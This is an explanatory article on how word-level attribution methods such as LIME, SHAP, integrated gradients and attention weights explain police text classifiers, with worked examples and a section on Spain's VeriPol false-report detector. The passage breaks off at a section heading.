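# Word-level explanations of text classifiers in police decision support

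## Police text classifiers and the explanations attached to them

A text classifier is a program, such as a spam filter, that assigns a text to a category or gives the probability that it belongs there. Police forces run classifiers over crime reports, tips from the public, interview statements and the contents of seized phones, mostly because they hold more text than officers can read. An output is called a flag if it prompts an officer to look at, question or prioritise something. Developers can attach an explanation to a flag, and a common kind scores each word by how much it raised or lowered the output. An officer who sees "recording" and "pay" highlighted in a report will naturally take those words as the reason for the flag. Whether the officer is right, and what would follow if so, depends on how the classifier computed its output.

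### What police classify text for

The most straightforward use of police text classifiers is screening incoming reports. The Dutch police have a set of models for this, described in the public Algorithm Register under *Text classification for undermining themes*. "Undermining" is the Dutch term for organised crime working its way into legitimate business and local government. Keyword searches did not always find the right reports, so the police trained models on their own staff's judgements of what was relevant. In the United States, the FBI ranks tips from the public. According to the Justice Department's inventory of AI uses, the highest-priority tips go to the front of the queue for human review. FedScoop reported that the bureau also runs language models over summaries of calls to catch anything the staff who took them missed.

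When police infiltrated EncroChat, an encrypted phone service, in 2020, Dutch investigators had far too many messages to read. The Netherlands Forensic Institute supplied a model, described in the Algorithm Register's *Threat To Life model* entry, that gives each message a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a threat. Dutch investigators had warned 22 people by July 2020, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch police used deep learning model to predict threats to life*, and the institute has since credited the model with helping to warn dozens. Neither figure counts the threats the model missed or the harmless messages it flagged, and the register entry acknowledges both kinds of error.

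Some classifiers have the harder task of assessing whether a statement is true. VeriPol, which the Spanish police used on robbery reports, estimated the probability that the complainant had made the robbery up. Others estimate something about the writer. The textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) lists identifying a text's author among the standard classification tasks and mentions its forensic use. A linguist with an anonymous letter may try to identify only the region its writer comes from. These tasks differ from screening for a subject such as blackmail, which anyone who reads a report can recognize. Reading a robbery report does not directly reveal that no robbery took place, so the classifier has to rely on words that tend to accompany the answer.

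### From a report to a flag

Suppose a man in Rotterdam tells a desk officer that a woman he met online recorded their video call and will send it to his colleagues unless he pays 500 euros. The officer files the report under extortion, so the vice department, which handles sextortion (blackmail with intimate images), might never see it.

The Algorithm Register's *Sextortion Classifier* entry describes a tool the police built to identify reports of sextortion. The tool collects reports from seven categories where sextortion may appear, including extortion, and processes their free text. Many decision trees, each a branching series of tests on the text, then produce a score between 0 and 1. The police have set the threshold at 0.52, and a vote among the trees decides whether the report counts as sextortion. The entry does not specify whether the threshold applies to each tree or to the trees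 together. If the vote is in favour, the tool passes on only the report's number. A vice investigator then opens the report, checks whether it concerns sextortion and decides what to do next.

A lower threshold would catch more sextortion cases but also send the vice department more unrelated reports. The register's stated reason for choosing 0.52 is to make the result "as good as possible", which does not explain how the police weighed missing victims against spending time on unrelated reports. A ranking, like the FBI's, needs no threshold, but a tip near the bottom of the queue may still wait a long time without anyone having decided to ignore it.

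A score of 0.6 is a useful probability only if about 60 in 100 texts with that score belong to the category. This depends on the base rate, the share of texts in actual use that belong to the category, and training data often has a different share. *Multilabel text classification of police registrations for cyber and digitized crime* (2024), a Dutch comparison of older and neural methods, used 7,439 police texts that annotators labelled by hand. The researchers drew them from 156,829 texts that search queries had picked out of the nearly four million in the 2016 police database. This was a sensible way to get enough examples of crimes that are rare in the full database. But a classifier that learns from such a sample will tend to give scores that are too high on the full database, unless someone corrects for the difference.

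### Adding up words, and reading them in context

A linear classifier is the easiest kind to understand. It uses features, which are measurable properties of the text such as the presence of a word, and training gives each feature a fixed weight. In Jurafsky and Martin's description, the classifier multiplies each feature's value by its weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability.

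An invented sextortion classifier gives "recording" a weight of 1.4, "pay" 1.1 and "colleagues" 0.8, with a constant of −2.9. The Rotterdam report contains each of these words once. The weights and constant add up to 0.4, which is the log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability) and corresponds to a probability of 0.60. This is above the threshold of 0.52, so the classifier flags the report. If the man had said "friends" instead of "colleagues", and "friends" had no weight, the sum would have been −0.4 and the probability 0.40, so the classifier would not have flagged the report. Anyone with the list of weights can redo this calculation by hand.

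Features need not be words. Jurafsky and Martin's example, a film-review classifier with weights assumed for illustration, also uses the length of the review. It gives one review a 0.70 probability of being positive. Length contributes 2.9 to the weighted sum, which totals only 0.8, and without length the probability would drop to about 0.11. A display that colours words has no obvious place to show this contribution.

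A neural text classifier has no such list. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long row of numbers. Each layer of the network then recalculates every row using the other tokens. Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as many small linear classifiers stacked in layers, with each layer's output used as the next layer's input. By the time the network computes its final score, the numbers it adds up no longer stand for particular words.

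The word "sleep" shows why a police classifier might use a neural network even though its workings are hard to explain. In the Dutch threat model, "sleep" can count towards a threat, depending on the context. "I'm going to sleep" and "he goes to sleep tonight" may need very different scores, which a single fixed weight for "sleep" cannot supply. The network stores a starting row of numbers for the token, but the row's effect on the score depends on the surrounding text and all the later layers, so printing out the parameters would not explain the score to an officer. In *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) contrast older features, which people chose and could understand, with these rows of numbers, whose individual positions have no ready meaning, and with models that often have billions of parameters.

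The sextortion tool uses decision trees, which are neither linear models nor neural networks. A person can follow the tests in one small tree, but a model that combines the votes of many trees, like a neural network, has no single weight for each word.

### Attributions, cues and shortcuts

Users of a classifier generally cannot tell which features its decisions rest on, according to the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Police Applications*. The German research project VIKING started from this problem, and one remedy it proposed was to display how strongly specific words influence a decision. Such a display is based on attributions. An attribution is the amount by which a feature or token raised or lowered the classifier's output for one text. In a linear classifier, it is the feature's weight times its value. For a neural classifier, it has to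 be estimated, for instance by removing words and measuring how the score changes, and estimation methods differ.

An attribution is part of a local explanation, which explains one prediction, whereas a global explanation describes the classifier's behaviour over many texts. The full list of weights in a linear classifier is a global explanation, while the three products that pushed the Rotterdam report's score over the threshold are a local one. The distinction matters because a word can decide one case but have little effect across ten thousand, and a defendant usually cares about their own case.

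A lexical cue is a word or phrase whose presence shifts a classifier's output. Many cues are harmless. For example, a classifier for blackmail should respond to "pay". A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to what the classifier is meant to detect. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) cite film-review classifiers that learned to rely on phrases such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review. Only the whole phrase conveys the rating, so scoring each word separately can make such a pattern hard to spot.

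For ethical reasons, the Dutch police keep a list of words that their undermining models may not use. The models can still use other words that correlate with the banned ones, as a street name can correlate with a nationality. Finding such words is one of the better uses of word scores.

### When a sensible highlight is wrong

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that people easily confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person.

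Suppose a neural classifier gives the Rotterdam report a score of 0.91, and the screen highlights "recording", "pay" and "colleagues". Any vice investigator would find those words plausible. But most sextortion reports in the training data came from one desk, whose officers end each one with the sentence "Complainant advised to save all chats", and this report has the sentence too. When a developer deletes the three highlighted words, the score falls to 0.89. When she restores them and deletes the closing sentence, it falls to 0.20. The classifier was relying on one desk's habit. The highlighting was plausible but unfaithful, so the investigator, who might have noticed the fault, had no reason to suspect it.

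An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful without anyone intending it. A developer may train a separate component to produce explanations that resemble those people write, and Jacovi and Goldberg point out that nothing then guarantees any link to the model's computation. They consider a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with its explanation and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. Asking users for their opinion is no safeguard, because they could recognise a faithful explanation on sight only if they already understood the model.

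Better decisions by users do little to prove that an explanation is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted and would make better decisions, even though the highlights did not show which words the model had used.

Testing faithfulness is therefore technical work, and it has no settled method. Deleting words, as the developer did, is a common test, but it can leave a garbled text unlike anything in the training data. Bastings and colleagues instead created cases where they knew which words mattered. They inserted artificial tokens that determined the label into part of the training data, confirmed that the resulting models followed them almost perfectly, and then checked which explanation methods ranked those tokens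 at the top. Some of the most popular configurations did badly even on simple shortcuts of this kind. Real police data contains no such planted tokens, so the correct explanation isn't known in advance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with substitute measures that rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

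### Four questions about one flag

Suppose the explanation is faithful after all. The flag on the Rotterdam report still raises four separate questions:

- Why did the model produce this output?
- Is the output correct, in that the report belongs in the category?
- Is the underlying claim true?
- Is the officer justified in acting?

Word scores address only why the model produced its output. The vice investigator reads the report to determine whether it concerns sextortion. Establishing whether the woman made the threat requires chat logs and bank records. The flag can be correct even if the man invented the story, because an invented sextortion report is still about sextortion. Whether the police may then demand data from a bank depends on their legal powers and the other evidence. An officer may also be justified in acting on a claim that later proves false, as when a message that looks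 like a murder plot turns out to be a joke.

In a detector of false reports, highlighted words show only how the program calculated its output. They look very much like evidence of lying because the output "false" is correct only if the complainant's claim is untrue. Word scores can weaken the case for relying on a flag, since an officer who learns that it rests on a desk's stock sentence has less reason to believe it. But this does not settle whether the complainant's claim is true.

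Another Dutch police tool, which helps victims of online trading fraud fill in their reports, gives a different type of reason. According to the Algorithm Register's *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud* entry, it can show which legal rules led to a particular question. A lawyer can dispute a legal rule, but it is much less clear how anyone would dispute a weight of 1.1 on "pay".

### Who receives the explanation

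Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that a system is interpretable only to somebody, and that what people need from an explanation depends on their role. In their example of a bail decision, the judge uses the prediction, the defendant lives with the result, and the defence lawyers become examiners of the system if there is an appeal. For a police text classifier the main recipients are these:

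| Recipient | What they must decide |
|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the classifier relies on shortcuts, and whether to repair or scrap it |
| Officer | Whether to read on, question someone or set the flag aside |
| Supervisor | Whether the unit should use the classifier at all, at what threshold, and whether officers rely on it sensibly |
| Defence lawyer | Whether to contest the flag and the steps that followed from it |
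| Judge | Whether those steps were lawful, and how much weight the resulting evidence deserves |
| Person flagged | Whether to challenge the decision, and with what facts |

Developers are best placed to use word scores because they can delete words, rerun the model and look at thousands of texts. *Explabox* (Robeer, Bron and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit for auditing text models at the Netherlands National Police. The toolkit produces local and global explanations and tests, for example, whether typing errors change the results. It is intended for developers, internal auditors, and legal and ethical oversight bodies.

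Officers have less time and usually see one case at a time. *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with twelve investigators at one British agency, who wanted a tool to give reasons for its predictions. One complained that existing tools produced many false positives, and another wanted a tool to indicate when its predictions were uncertain. The wish for reasons is understandable, but twelve people at one agency cannot represent the profession.

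Dutch police tools differ in how much they show staff. The undermining models come with explanations, and staff can switch the suggestions off. The sextortion tool shows only the report number, so that investigators do not rely on its assessment. According to the Algorithm Register's *BEAR* entry, analysts who use BEAR, a program that sorts documents by the topics of their sentences, must be able to explain their own assessment of what they find. A list of word scores would not be enough to meet this requirement.

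The recipients' interests also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may fear applicants who understand its model well enough to game it. Police have the same worry about drug dealers learning which words to avoid, but a person the classifier has wrongly flagged may need to know those words to show where it went wrong.

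## How word scores are computed

### Weight times value

Take an invented linear classifier that, like VeriPol, estimates whether a robbery report is false. It looks for three words, and each feature is 1 if the word occurs in the report and 0 if it does not:

log-odds = −0.5 + 1.2 helmet + 0.9 behind − 0.8 face

A woman reports that a man in a helmet grabbed her bag from behind and that she never saw his face. The report contains all three words, so the log-odds are −0.5 + 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.8, a probability of 69%. Without "helmet", the log-odds would be −0.4, a probability of 40%. Each word's attribution is its weight times its value, which gives 1.2, 0.9 and −0.8. These attributions and the constant add up exactly to the log-odds.

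The word "face" lowers the output because it is present, even though the woman said she did not see a face. A classifier that only checks which words are present detects "face" in both "I saw his face" and "I never saw his face".

The scores also add up only in log-odds. Removing "helmet" lowers the probability by 29 percentage points, removing "behind" lowers it by 21, and removing "face" raises it by 14. These changes sum to a drop of 36 points, but removing all three words lowers the probability by only 31. Removing "helmet" from a report that mentions "behind" but not "face" lowers the probability by 23 points instead of 29. A display that gives word scores in percentages therefore needs more care than one in log-odds, even for the simplest kind of classifier.

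Many linear text classifiers give each word a graded value instead of 0 or 1, commonly TF-IDF, which is high for a word that occurs often in this text but in few other texts. A word's attribution is still its weight times its value. But the usual version of TF-IDF rescales all the values in a text together, so deleting one word slightly changes the value of every other word. As a result, the output may not fall by exactly the deleted word's attribution.

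### Leaving one word out

For a neural classifier, the simplest estimate comes from deleting one word, running the classifier again and comparing:

score of a word = output for the full text − output for the text without the word

For the helmet classifier, this gives back 1.2, 0.9 and −0.8, provided the comparison is in log-odds. The methods start to give different scores when the effect of one word depends on another.

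Suppose a neural detector of false robbery reports has picked up a pattern in its training data. A stolen phone means little by itself, and so does a mention of insurance, but reports with both were often false. In log-odds above an empty text, "phone" alone gives 0.2, "insurance" alone gives 0.4, and both together give 2.0. If x is 1 when "phone" is present and y is 1 when "insurance" is present, the output is

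f = 0.2x + 0.4y + 1.4xy

The last term, 1.4, is an interaction, an effect that appears only when both words do. Deleting "phone" lowers the output from 2.0 to 0.4, so its score is 1.6. Deleting "insurance" instead lowers it to 0.2, so its score is 1.8. The scores sum to 3.4, although the output for the whole text is only 2.0 higher than for an empty one. Both scores include the 1.4 because deleting either word removes it. Each score is still correct, since deleting that word does lower the output by that amount.

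Deletion can also understate a word's influence. If a report contains both "gun" and "pistol", and the classifier needs only one of them, deleting either one alone doesn't change the output, so both words score zero. A reader of the scores would conclude that the weapon did not matter.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes many words at once and in many combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it as a way to explain any classifier by imitating it, near one text, with a simple linear model. For a text it works like this:

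1. Make thousands of copies of the text, each with a random set of words removed.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more closely it resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present. Its coefficients are the word scores.

In symbols, LIME looks for the constant b and the scores w that minimise

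Σ π(z) × (f(z) − b − Σ wᵢzᵢ)²

where z records which words a copy contains, f(z) is the classifier's output for it and π(z) is its weight. The function that sets the weights is the kernel. LIME can also limit how many words it reports, so a word missing from the display may still have had some effect.

With two words there are four copies: the full text, "phone" alone, "insurance" alone and the empty text. If all four count equally, the best fit has a constant of −0.35 and scores of 0.9 for "phone" and 1.1 for "insurance". This fit is off by 0.35 on every copy, predicting 1.65 instead of 2.0 for the full text, because adding separate effects for the two words cannot reproduce an interaction between them. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the text. They suggest measuring the fit and showing it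 to the user, which would be useful in any police display that uses LIME.

LIME's scores change if the kernel gives more weight to copies close to the original. As the weight of the empty text approaches zero, the scores approach 1.6 and 1.8, the same as deletion. Three texts then remain, and a linear model with a constant and two scores can fit them exactly. This model predicts −1.4 for the empty text, but that text no longer affects the fit.

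*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) gives the formula for LIME's default kernel. For a two-word text, the formula assigns a weight of 1 to the full text, about 0.50 to each one-word text and about 0.0003 to the empty text. If each of these four texts enters the fit once, the word scores are 1.60 and 1.80 to two decimals. In practice, LIME draws the texts at random, so the scores also depend on how often each text is drawn.

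LIME only requires running the classifier, so a police force can use it on a purchased system without access to the system's internals. It can also expose a flawed model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that for linear classifiers, LIME gives each word a score of approximately its weight times its TF-IDF value, which is a sensible result for a model whose word contributions are already known.

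### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To score the words in a text, the method starts with no words, adds them one at a time and records how much each one changes the classifier's output. Because the change can depend on the order in which words are added, a word's score is its average change over every possible order.

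If "phone" comes first, it adds 0.2. If it comes second, it adds 1.6, since "insurance" is already there. The average is 0.9. "Insurance" adds 0.4 or 1.8, an average of 1.1. The scores sum to 2.0, exactly the gap between the full and the empty text, because each word receives half of the 1.4. The general formula for word i in a text of n words is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

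where the sum runs over every set S of the other words. The bracket with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their SHAP method on these values. They proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once among methods that explain an output as a sum of word scores:

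- The scores, plus a starting value, add up to the output.
- A missing feature gets no score.
- If the classifier changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the word's score does not fall.

These conditions are reasonable, but someone who wants to know what would happen if a single word were removed doesn't need the scores to add up.

Exact Shapley values require the classifier's output for every subset of the words, so developers use approximations. Kernel SHAP fits a linear model to sampled copies of the text, as LIME does, but weights them with a different kernel. This kernel gives the empty text and the full text infinite weight, which forces the fitted model to match the classifier's output on both. In the phone example, the constant must then be 0 and the scores must sum to 2.0, and the best fit under those constraints is 0.9 and 1.1. Lundberg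 and Lee point out that LIME's kernel, which its designers chose by judgement, does not produce Shapley values in general.

LIME with equal weights matched the Shapley values above only because the text had two words. If three words raise the output by 1 when all are present and otherwise have no effect, each has a Shapley value of 1/3, but LIME with equal weights gives each a score of 1/4.

Other methods use the structure of the classifier. Deep SHAP passes scores backwards through the layers of a neural network, treating the inputs as independent and parts of the network as linear. TreeSHAP calculates SHAP values for decision trees efficiently and exactly (Zia and Malik, 2026, *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*). It would suit a tool such as the Dutch sextortion classifier, which combines votes from many trees.

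### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes slightly. In a linear classifier, the gradient for a feature is its weight, so gradient times input equals weight times value. For a neural network, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls this product a reasonable starting point for an attribution method.

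In the phone example, the gradient for x is 0.2 + 1.4y, which is 1.6 when "insurance" is present. The gradient for y is 0.4 + 1.4x, or 1.8. Both inputs are 1, so the scores are 1.6 and 1.8, the same as with deletion. The two methods agree because this function changes at a constant rate in each word when the other is held fixed. The output of a real network usually curves, so the gradient at the actual text can be a poor guide to what happens when a word is deleted.

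A real network represents each token as a row of numbers, so the gradient for a token is also a row. Gradient times input multiplies the two rows position by position and adds up the products. Some tools report only the size of the gradient row. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) point out that such scores are never negative, so a word that lowered the output looks the same as one that raised it. In a display for police officers, this could make a detail that counted in the complainant's favour look like a reason for suspicion.

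Gradients fail where the output has levelled off. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 with the first mention of "gun" and stays at 1 however many times the word is repeated. In a report with two mentions, the gradient is zero, so the word's score is also zero, even though the word accounts for the entire output. Sundararajan and colleagues used a function of the same shape to argue that gradients alone are inadequate.

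Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the way from a baseline to the actual input. The baseline is the reference input against which an attribution is measured, such as an empty text. The method moves all the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values at the same pace:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. Along this path, the gradient for "phone" is 0.2 + 1.4α, which averages 0.9, and the gradient for "insurance" is 0.4 + 1.4α, which averages 1.1. The scores always sum to the difference between the outputs for the text and the baseline. In the gun example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the two mentions gives the correct total of 1.

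A computer replaces the integral with a sum over small steps. If it takes one step and measures the gradient only at the end, the scores are 1.6 and 1.8, the same as gradient times input. With 20 steps, the scores are 0.935 and 1.135. They add up to 2.07, close to the correct total of 2.0, and the developer can use the difference to judge how rough the approximation still is. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check and found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%.

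Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on "phone" and "insurance", but they can disagree in other cases. In an example adapted from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two word counts. A text contains "phone" once and "insurance" three times, so the output is 1. Integrated gradients increase both counts from zero in proportion, so "phone" always has the smaller count and gets a score of 1, while "insurance" gets 0. In the Shapley calculation, whichever word is added second raises the output from 0 to 1, so averaging over both orders gives each word 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

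The creators of integrated gradients also argued that it was the only method of its kind to satisfy certain conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness under several other sets of conditions. Shapley values also have a uniqueness proof, so these proofs can help someone choose between the two methods only if they have already decided which conditions matter.

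### Different questions about the same text

Each method's results for "phone" and "insurance" are correct by its own definition. The methods address different questions and require very different amounts of computation. In this table, n is the number of distinct words in the text.

| Method | "phone" | "insurance" | Sum | Question | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.4 | How far would the output fall without this word? | n + 1 runs |
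| Gradient times input | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.4 | How fast does the output change with this word at the actual text, scaled by the word's value? | One run and one backward pass |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 | Which linear model best fits all the shortened texts? | 5,000 runs by default |
| LIME, empty text ignored | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.4 | Which linear model best fits the texts nearest the original? | 5,000 runs by default |
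| Shapley values | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 | How much does this word add on average, over every order of adding words? | 2ⁿ runs if exact, fewer with sampling |
| Integrated gradients | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 | How much does this word add as all the words grow from the baseline together? | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations |

Suppose the police set the threshold at 1.0 above the output for an empty text, and a defence lawyer wants to know whether the detector would have flagged the report without "insurance". Deleting the word shows that it would not, because the output falls to 0.2. If the lawyer has only the Shapley value of 1.1, she may subtract it from 2.0 and get 0.9 instead of 0.2. Both figures are below 1.0, but with a threshold of 0.5 she would wrongly conclude that the report would still have been flagged. Deletion is the wrong tool for dividing the output of 2.0 between the words, because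 the deletion scores add up to 3.4.

Computing time matters once a text is longer than a sentence. If one run of the classifier takes a hundredth of a second, a report with 200 distinct words takes about two seconds with deletion and about fifty with LIME. At that speed, exact Shapley values would take nearly three hours for 20 distinct words and about four months for 30. Kernel SHAP avoids this by sampling, which introduces some error. Weight times value in a linear classifier takes one multiplication per word.

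These figures are rough, because some classifiers run much faster than others and a computer can process many copies at once. Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a model with 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 copies. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took them about ten minutes. Gradient methods need much less computation for large networks, but they require access to the network's internals and do not work on ordinary decision trees, whose output changes in jumps.

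### Choices that change the scores

With any method, the scores also depend on several settings that a display rarely shows, and the baseline is one of the most important. The scores of 0.9 and 1.1 use an empty text as the baseline. If the baseline is instead a report that already mentions a phone, as many robbery reports do, the classifier's output for it is 0.2, which leaves a difference of 1.8 to explain. Shapley values and integrated gradients both give "phone" 0, because it occurs in both texts, and give "insurance" all 1.8. Changing only the baseline therefore removes "phone" from the explanation, although its score was almost equal to that of "insurance" before.

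SHAP commonly compares a text with an average over other texts. For a linear classifier with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the score as the weight times the difference between the word's value and its average value. If one in ten reports mentions a helmet, "helmet" in the first example scores 1.2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.08. With this comparison, absent words can also have scores. If six in ten reports mention "face", its absence from a report scores −0.8 × (0 − 0.6) = 0.48. A display that only colours words would leave out this score and the length of the text.

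For neural text classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every token's row is all zeros, which matches no real text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers, so a row of zeros represents a complete lack of importance. They also advise checking that the output at the baseline is close to zero. If a detector already gave the baseline a high score, its explanations would leave out much of its output.

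A word's score also depends on how the method removes the word. Deleting "not" from "he did not threaten me" produces a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Replacing it with a token for an unknown word leaves a gap that the network may react to. Lopardo and colleagues derived the scores LIME computes for a small network when it replaces words this way. In that case, a word's score is near zero whenever the network treats the word and the replacement token about alike, so a different token could change the score.

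Texts with many words removed are a particular problem for LIME and Shapley values. LIME chooses the number of words to remove at random, from one to all of them, so the average copy has lost about half its distinct words. A drop in the output may then show only that the network was never trained on such texts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this a formal condition, counting an attribution as faithful only if the model was trained on the kind of altered input that defines the attribution, or if its training explicitly allowed for such input. A classifier trained only on complete police reports does not meet this condition.

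Neural classifiers process tokens, which can be pieces of words, so a word's score may have to combine the scores of several tokens. A network might split "blackmailed" into "black", "mail" and "ed", with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.3. Adding them gives the word 0.6, while averaging gives 0.2, which could move it from the top of the list to the middle. Scores can also depend on the language of the text. Dutch writes "phone insurance" as a single word, *telefoonverzekering*. If it had the same effect as the two English words together, deleting it would remove the whole 2.0, and there would be no interaction between words to make the methods' scores differ. Lopardo and colleagues leave open how to reconcile methods that remove whole words with networks that process pieces of words, and list this mismatch as a question for further work.

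LIME removes every occurrence of a word together and gives the word one score. If "he" refers to the suspect in one sentence and a passer-by in another, a reader cannot tell from the score how much each use contributed.

Methods that sample are also noisy, because each run draws different copies. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to this, but Zia and Malik refer to documented instability across repeated runs, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users should not overlook the uncertainty in fitting LIME's linear model. A text with 30 distinct words has over a billion possible subsets, and 5,000 copies can cover very few of them. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the scores stabilize as the number of copies grows, but the number their proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. That may be far more copies than are needed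 in practice, so the proof is little help in judging how noisy a particular explanation is. Running LIME several times on the same report is a better check. Fixing the random numbers makes every run give the same result, but this only hides the noise.

The width of the kernel controls how quickly a copy loses weight as words are removed. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it, and using more copies would not help. In one of their examples, the word "came" had a negative score with a narrow kernel and a positive one with the default width. An officer who saw both explanations would not know whether the word had counted for or against the prediction.

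These choices add to the differences between methods. Using hotel, restaurant and film reviews, Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) found in *Many Faces of Feature Importance* that the words ranked highest varied considerably with the model and the method. An explanation reported without its method, baseline and settings is therefore hard for others to check.

### Attention weights

Many neural text classifiers already compute numbers that look like word scores. When such a classifier recalculates the row of numbers for one token, it takes a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The weights, called attention weights, add up to 1, and a developer can display them with almost no extra computation. A network usually has several sets of weights in each layer, so the developer must decide how to combine them. Lai and colleagues, for example, averaged the twelve sets in the final layer of one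 network.

In 2019, researchers began to dispute whether these weights explain anything. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested them on a range of language tasks and found that they often did not correlate with gradient-based scores. They also found very different attention weights that led to equivalent predictions. They saw little reason to accept "phone" as the explanation if attention on "the" could have given the same result.

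In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the experiment left an implausible amount of freedom, because Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights without changing the rest of the trained network. The substituted weights might never arise in a network trained to use them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete networks to produce alternative weights, and the weights from ordinary training performed better. They also argued that attention could be one explanation without being the only one. This is a fair reply to the objection about alternatives, but it does not establish that the highlighted words drove a particular prediction.

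Mathematical analysis gives a clearer reason to doubt attention weights as word scores. Lopardo and colleagues analysed a small network with one layer of attention and showed that what the network does with a token after the attention step matters as much as the attention itself. Later calculations can cancel the effect of a token with a high weight or make it count against the category. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a token counts for or against the category. In one film review, "popular" ranked as the most important word by attention, but neither LIME nor any of the gradient methods ranked it first. The proof covers only a single layer, but more layers give a network more opportunities to change what the attention step passes on.

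Researchers still use attention, usually with some further step. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention over the sentences of a legal case as an explanation, and tests it by removing the sentences with the highest weights to see whether the predictions change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes attention rollout and relevance propagation as standard methods for attention-based networks. Attention rollout combines the weights across all layers. Relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the attention and the other calculations, preserving the total at each layer. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls the question contested, and notes that most of the earlier evidence comes from classifiers rather than models that generate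 text. Police text classifiers are therefore similar to the models in which researchers found the problems. If an attention map highlights "insurance", the developer still has to remove the word and run the classifier again to find out whether it affected the result.

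## The word weights of VeriPol, a detector of false robbery reports

The Spanish National Police presented VeriPol, its detector of false robbery reports, in 2018 and stopped using it in October 2024, according to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025). VeriPol is a linear classifier with published weights, so multiplying a word's weight by its value gives that word's exact contribution to the score. This makes it a good test of how much a reader can learn from word scores whose faithfulness is not in doubt. Its developers, Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues, presented the weights as evidence of "how we lie to the Police" in *Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports* (2018).

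### The reports and their labels

The training data were 1,122 robbery reports filed in Spain in 2015, 588 labelled "false" and 534 labelled "true". Each contained only the complainant's statement as a police officer recorded it, without personal details, the location or other people's accounts. An officer with long experience of interrogation and lie detection reviewed and classified the reports over two years. The team dropped many reports whose classification was uncertain, so training and testing used only the clearer cases. The officer received potentially true and potentially false reports in alternation, so somebody must have sorted them beforehand, by a criterion that Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues do not describe.

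Sources differ on the basis for the labels. The 2018 paper describes the officer's review and does not mention a confession or conviction as a condition for inclusion. Scientific American's *An Algorithm That Can Spot When People Lie to the Police* reported that all the cases were closed, with either a convicted thief or a complainant who had confessed to inventing the crime. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, a University of Valencia review that she coordinated, also describes closed and verified cases. The accounts are compatible if the officer reviewed closed cases. But the team said it dropped so many reports because of uncertainty, and a conviction or confession should leave little doubt.

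### From words to features

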